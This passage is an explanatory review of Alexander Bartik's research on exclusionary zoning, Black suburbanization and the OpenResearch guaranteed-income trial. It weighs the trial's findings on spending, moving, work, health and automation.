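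Two-thirds of local governments require residential lots to be at least 5,000 square feet everywhere in their territory. The lowest minimum lot size is above 10,000 square feet in 17 percent of local governments and above half an acre in 7 percent. Nearly half of local governments require at least half an acre in some part of their territory.

A place can have value-capture zoning without exclusionary zoning, or the reverse. Santa Ana, California, is fairly high on value capture and low on exclusion, while Novi, a suburb of Detroit, is the opposite. Darien, Connecticut, is high on both, and Cleveland is low on both.

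Value capture is strongest near city centers, and lot sizes tend to increase toward the suburbs, mainly in the Northeast and to a lesser extent in the Midwest. Bartik and colleagues find that a town's building density in 1940 and the amount of manufacturing in its county account for about 40 percent of these regional differences. Small towns near factories may have wanted to keep out pollution, or factory workers, many of whom were immigrants or not white. The data can't separate these motives. Despite its reputation, California has fairly ordinary lot-size rules, but it has the longest potential waits for approval. A reform that helped in Connecticut might therefore do little in California.

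Towns with more exclusionary rules have richer and whiter populations, higher test scores and more local revenue per student. Gupta suggests in arpitrage that local school funding gives wealthy families a reason to gather in suburbs and keep others out, though he says the data cannot prove it. Wealth could also lead to the rules, since residents who are already wealthy may vote for large lots.

The evidence that exclusionary rules reduce building is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Across the country, places with more of these rules add less housing when prices rise. But among towns in the same metropolitan area, the estimated link shrinks from −0.74 to −0.10 (standard error 0.10), and the link with building permits disappears. Within metropolitan areas, the rules are still associated with expensive housing and a shortage of apartment buildings. They may therefore affect what kind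 of homes a town has more than how many it adds.

### A model of competing towns

To explain why cities and suburbs choose different rules, the authors built a model with one center, one suburb, and households on high or low wages. Households move until neither place is better, which happens when

a + ln s = (1 − γ)(ln r + ln T) + ln n

Every letter except γ compares the center with the suburb. The gap in amenities is a, and the ratio of public services is s. The drawbacks are r, the ratio of rents; T, the ratio of one plus the housing tax, which represents value capture; and n, the ratio of populations, included because crowding makes a place less pleasant. Households spend a share 1 − γ of their income on housing.

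If that share is 30 percent and the center's amenities improve by an amount worth 5 percent of income, then with everything else unchanged, T can rise by about 18 percent before anyone has a reason to leave, which is why attractive cities can charge developers so much.

A suburb can instead set a minimum amount of housing per household, which drives out people on low wages. It loses taxpayers, but those who remain each pay more, and less crowding attracts other high earners. A large city cannot do this profitably because there aren't enough rich households to fill it.

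The model assumes that moving is free, which is more plausible for a move across town than for the long-distance moves in Bartik's earlier research. The authors also designed the model to explain patterns they had already found, so its fit to those patterns is not an independent test.

### Black Americans' move to the suburbs

Exclusionary suburbs are whiter than other places, but the number of Black Americans living in suburbs has grown since 1970. Bartik and Evan Mast of the University of Notre Dame studied this growth in a paper that the University of Illinois lists as a 2026 publication in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The first version, *Black Suburbanization and the Evolution of Spatial Inequality Since 1970* (2021), used census data on 40 large metropolitan areas. The share of Black Americans living in these areas' suburbs rose from 16 to 36 percent, and their number from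 4 million to 13 million. The share living in the central cities fell from 41 to 24 percent. The shift is about as large as the Great Migration of Black southerners to other regions after the Second World War.

The first version suggested several causes, including rising Black incomes. A later version, *Black Suburbanization* (Bartik and Mast, 2021), estimated how much each cause contributed. Changes in what suburbs offered relative to cities explain about 60 percent of the shift, and changes in relative housing prices explain about 30 percent. Rising education, gentrification and movement between regions contributed little.

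Black Americans who moved to the suburbs generally reached better-off neighborhoods. In 1970 the average Black American's neighborhood had 61 percent of the income of the average white American's, and this has since risen to 66 percent. For Black residents of central cities, the figure fell from 58 to 50 percent. These numbers describe neighborhoods, and the first pair covers Black people in both cities and suburbs. JBHE's *Study Analyzes the Recent Increase in Black Suburban Populations* mistakenly presents them as the incomes of suburban and city residents themselves. Part of the decline in cities reflects who left. Bartik and Mast found signs that higher earners were more likely to move to the suburbs, and their leaving lowers a neighborhood's average income even if nobody who stays earns less.

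Those who stayed lost neighbors and, in some places, probably schools and shops. City neighborhoods that were poor and mostly Black in 1970 have since lost 60 percent of their Black residents and 40 percent of their total population. Gentrification explains little of this, because most of the loss was in neighborhoods that are still poor and mostly Black. Across central cities, about a third of the decline in Black population since 2000 comes from slower natural growth (births minus deaths). The rest comes from migration, and the recent worsening is due to people under 35, who are now less likely to move to cities or stay in them.

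White residents left the suburbs in much smaller numbers than they had left cities in earlier decades. This helped Black newcomers keep their gains, but it also kept prices up. Capital B, a news outlet, quotes Mast as saying that this stopped suburbs from becoming affordable for poorer Black households. Income segregation among Black Americans has nearly doubled since 1970, and suburbanization accounts for well over half of the increase.

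Bartik and Mast warn that programs that help families leave poor neighborhoods may harm those neighborhoods, and cash payments could do the same if recipients use them to move.

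## The OpenResearch guaranteed-income study and Bartik's part in it

One of many questions in the OpenResearch study is whether people use cash to move. The trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions on spending or work. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month for comparison.

The study began at Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. In 2016 its president, Sam Altman, called for research on a universal basic income, and its nonprofit research arm started a pilot in Oakland, California. According to BIEN, an international network on basic income, the pilot aimed for about 100 participants but enrolled fewer than ten. The researchers had struggled to ensure that people would not lose means-tested benefits by accepting the cash. In 2018 the team announced a new design, with $1,000 and $50 groups in two states. The research arm took the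 name OpenResearch in 2020 and is now independent of Y Combinator.

Bartik had joined by the time the team wrote its pre-analysis plan for employment. Researchers file such a plan before they know the results, to record which outcomes they will test and how. He is the second of five authors on the plan, *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*. In it, Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues call the organization Open Research Lab, which suggests they wrote it in 2020 or later, though Bartik may have started work on the study well before that. He has other ties to people around the study, but they do not explain how he came to join. Marianne Bertrand, a co-author of the pandemic surveys, is one of its advisers, and the team thanks the Inclusive Economy Lab at the University of Chicago, where Bartik is a Poverty Lab affiliate.

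The other principal investigators are the economists Eva Vivalt and Sarah Miller, the political scientist David Broockman and two researchers who lead the qualitative work. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, leads the study. Bartik is the first author of the paper on spending and household finances. He also leads a federal grant for the health research, which runs from June 2023 to April 2028 and paid the University of Illinois $479,401 in the 2024 fiscal year. The grant summary, NIH's *Experimental evidence on the relationship between income and health*, includes plans to follow participants long after the payments ended.

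### How the trial worked

Participants were aged 21 to 40 at enrollment and had 2019 household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. They lived in nine counties in and around Chicago and nine or ten in and around Dallas, which included big cities, smaller cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. All participants got $50 a month from enrollment onward, and they didn't know when they enrolled that some of them would later get $1,000.

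In October 2020 the researchers sorted participants into groups of three similar people and randomly chose one from each group to receive the larger payment. The larger payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants' household income had averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 percent. At the start, about 58 percent of participants had a job and 57 percent had children at home. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse for research on employment programs, reports that 32 percent had a disability.

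Illinois addressed the problem that had held up the Oakland pilot by passing a law in 2019 that prevented research payments from affecting most state benefits. Texas passed no such law, so some participants there could lose food assistance. The organizers excluded people who received federal disability benefits or stood to lose housing assistance.

Many earlier cash experiments lost track of participants, but in this one 97 percent answered the main survey halfway through and 96 percent answered the one near the end. The $50 helped by giving the comparison group a reason to stay in touch. The team also used credit reports, college enrollment data, time diaries kept on a phone app, and the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies.

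The payments alone came to about $39.6 million, with $36 million going to the group that received larger payments and $3.6 million to the group that received smaller ones. Private donors supported the program and the research. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and J-PAL also gave research grants.

### Where the money went

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, compare what the two groups bought, saved and owed. The people on $1,000 a month received $950 more than the others and reported spending $310 a month more, with a confidence interval of $184 to $435. Spending on food rose by $67, rent by $52, and car payments and insurance by $30. Gifts and loans to family and charity rose by $22, the largest percentage increase at about 26 percent. Alcohol, tobacco, drugs and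 gambling together accounted for about $13.

The paper's main estimate is the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that people spend. Households reported spending only 33 cents of each extra dollar. They gave up another 22 cents in earnings by working less, and their net worth fell by about 3 cents. This leaves roughly 47 cents unaccounted for.

Bartik and his co-authors think that people spent most of the missing money on purchases they forgot to report. The comparison group's reported spending closely matched that of similar households in the federal Consumer Expenditure Survey, which captures only about 73 percent of comparable spending in the national accounts. If all the missing money was spending, the marginal propensity to consume is 100 − 22 + 3, or 81 cents per dollar. It is 65 cents if households were $5,000 better off at the end of the three years, which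 is near the highest figure consistent with the data.

These figures depend on the rest of the calculation being right. The January 2026 version of the team's employment paper puts lost household earnings at 28 cents per dollar instead of 22, and its version of the calculation implies that people spent 59 to 75 cents. It is also unclear what the unreported purchases were. After the payments ended, the researchers asked about large irregular costs over the three years, such as down payments on homes, renovations and court fines. Only money given to other people had clearly risen, by about $770, and the survey already included that.

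Even the lowest estimate is far above what a standard economic theory predicts. According to the permanent income hypothesis, people who know that a windfall will end should spread it over the rest of their lives. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) calculate that recipients following this rule would have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent only $95 more a month.

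Recipients saved little. Their financial assets rose by about $1,000, but their debts rose by about $1,800 and their other assets fell by about $200, so their net worth was roughly $1,000 lower than the comparison group's. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a gain of more than $5,600 from payments that totaled $34,200 above the comparison group's. Net worth seems to have risen in the second year and fallen in the third, as if households had built up savings and then spent them. Recipients' view of their own finances also improved early on, but by the third year they felt no more secure than the comparison group. Bartik and colleagues conclude that temporary payments can cover basic needs and steady a household's spending, but that policymakers who want to build wealth may need permanent payments or a different policy.

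The payments also raised the share of people who moved by about 4 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. Most movers stayed in the same area. About 12 percent of the comparison group moved to a different commuting zone, the unit Bartik had used to study the China shock, and the payments raised this share by 1.8 points. In his moving-costs model, a $10,000 relocation subsidy made almost no difference. The trial gave people more than three times as much, though they could keep it without moving. The small response again suggests that lack of money is not what keeps most people in a place. The trial could not test Bartik and Mast's concern about the neighborhoods that people leave, because its 1,000 recipients were spread too thinly across counties to change any one neighborhood.

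### Effects on work

Vivalt and colleagues first released the employment paper in July 2024, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2026, according to the University of Illinois. The estimated effects on work grew between the first release and publication.

| Version | Fall in recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments | Fall in share with a job | Income lost per dollar received |
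|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt and colleagues, July 2024 | $1,500 | 2.0 points | At least 12 cents (recipient), 21 cents (household) |
| Vivalt and colleagues, abstract online in May 2025 | $2,000 | 3.9 points | Not in the abstract |
| Vivalt and colleagues, September 2025 | $1,800 | 3.9 points | 16 cents (recipient), 29 cents (household) |
| Vivalt and colleagues, January 2026 | $1,800 | 4.1 points | 16 cents (recipient), 28 cents (household) |

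Much of the change in the employment figure probably comes from the state earnings records. In the January 2026 version, the share of recipients with a job falls by 2.3 percentage points in the surveys alone and by 6.6 points in the state records alone. The preferred figure of 4.1 combines the two. People can misreport their work in a survey, while the state records miss some contract and gig jobs and cover only the participants whom the researchers could match.

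An extra $950 a month is $11,400 a year, so the $1,800 loss was about 16 cents per extra dollar. For the whole household, the loss was about $3,200, or 28 cents per extra dollar.

Both dollar figures are approximate. The $1,800 combines a $1,600 fall in wages with a fall of about $200 in other income. The wage estimate has a standard error of $900, so on its own it is only weak evidence of any fall. A single survey question about yearly income gave a larger and statistically clearer drop of $2,400. For the household figure, the team roughly scaled down the $4,300 fall implied by participants' answers, because the single question also seemed to overstate the fall in recipients' own income. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that the income of other people in the household fell by about $1,700 a year. Adding the recipient's $1,800 makes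 $3,500, which is close to the team's household figure.

Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week on average, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Most of the reduction came from people not working at all rather than working shorter hours, which makes sense if low-paid jobs rarely let people choose their hours. Time diaries show that recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. Time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work barely changed.

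Recipients' spells without work lengthened by 0.8 months, from an average of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. Supporters of cash payments often hope the money will let people hold out for a better job. The researchers asked about pay, benefits, stability, training and daily conditions, and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not clearly more likely to start one. College enrollment and degrees did not rise significantly overall. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the evidence for this is weak. They also cut back their work more than older recipients.

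The gap in work grew over the study, then narrowed as the payments ended. In the state records, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the last payment. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that time away from work does lasting damage, but it covers only a short period.

Recipients had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but both then returned to the comparison group's level. Measures of physical health, including blood tests, did not improve. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) report that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. The parents also reported more developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching more carefully. Political participation did not change, and political preferences changed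 very little.

### Is the fall in work a reason to oppose cash payments?

Critics of guaranteed income can point out that households lost 28 cents of their own income for every dollar they received and did not get better jobs or qualifications. In their view, a program meant to reduce poverty partly replaced earnings with public money. Vivalt and colleagues accept these facts but offer a second interpretation. Recipients could have spent all the money on goods but chose to use some of it for time off, which suggests that they valued the time highly. Many were presumably glad to spend less time at their jobs.

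That is a good argument that the payments made recipients better off. It is a weaker argument for making taxpayers fund them, because a voter might gladly pay for someone's rent and food but not for their leisure. The fall in work adds little to the government's cost. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that it reduces tax revenue by about 4 cents per dollar paid out, so giving someone a dollar costs the government around $1.04. Households bear most of the lost income themselves. Still, a program that delivers about a dollar of benefit per dollar of cost may compare poorly with the best programs for children, which often have much higher returns.

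Before releasing the results, the team asked researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them. The researchers came fairly close on how much less people would work but were too optimistic about wages and education. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that cash transfers pay for themselves through better careers than for the claim that they make people stop working.

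Evidence from other programs seems mixed. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomized American pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. On average, the pilots raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 people receiving the main payment lowered it by 3.2 points. Larger trials are usually more reliable, but these four presumably include the OpenResearch study, so they are not fully independent evidence for its findings.

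*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, examined more than 40 pilots and came to the opposite conclusion, that cash strengthens employment. It reports substantial increases in full-time work in nearly 60 percent of programs. But its evidence mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, and an increase among recipients means little without a comparison group. In the OpenResearch study, for example, employment rose from 58 to 72 percent among recipients, but from 59 to 74 percent in the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Both sides of this debate are connected to the study, whose advisers include Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute and Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project.

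A permanent national program could have larger or smaller effects than the trial. People might be more willing to leave a job if they knew the payments would never stop, or they might see less reason to take time off during a particular three years. The trial did not raise taxes to fund the payments, and it was too small to affect local wages or rents. Most existing American cash programs also reduce benefits as earnings rise, which discourages work in a way these payments did not.

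### What the study can say about automation

Altman's original interest was in automation. In 2016 he expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating great wealth, and he predicted "some version of [basic income] at a national scale." The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* attributes the project to his belief that people may need a basic income as AI takes their jobs. Altman, who now runs OpenAI, sits on OpenResearch's board.

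The trial took place in almost the opposite conditions, with employers hiring as the economy recovered from the pandemic and wages rising fast for low-paid workers. The employment results show how many people choose to work less when they have extra money and jobs are available. After mass job losses, the more pressing question would be how people live when they want work and cannot find it.

For most participants, the $1,000 a month supplemented other income. Average household income in the comparison group was about $48,000 a year during the study, so the payments would replace only about a quarter of an average household's income if it lost everything else. If millions of people lost their jobs at once, wages, prices and tax revenue would also change, and a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot measure those effects.

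Some of the findings may still help predict how displaced workers would use cash. Recipients spent most of the money on ordinary needs, as displaced workers probably would too. Education did not clearly rise, which suggests that displaced workers might not use cash to retrain, although the strong job market gave recipients less reason to do so.

Bartik's papers with the team present the trial mainly as research on poverty policy and household behavior, and their conclusions do not discuss automation. His profile at the AImpact Center describes his research interest broadly, as how "new policies, tools, and technologies" affect people, labor markets and cities. This description is not a forecast about AI and jobs, and Altman's predictions should not be attributed to Bartik.
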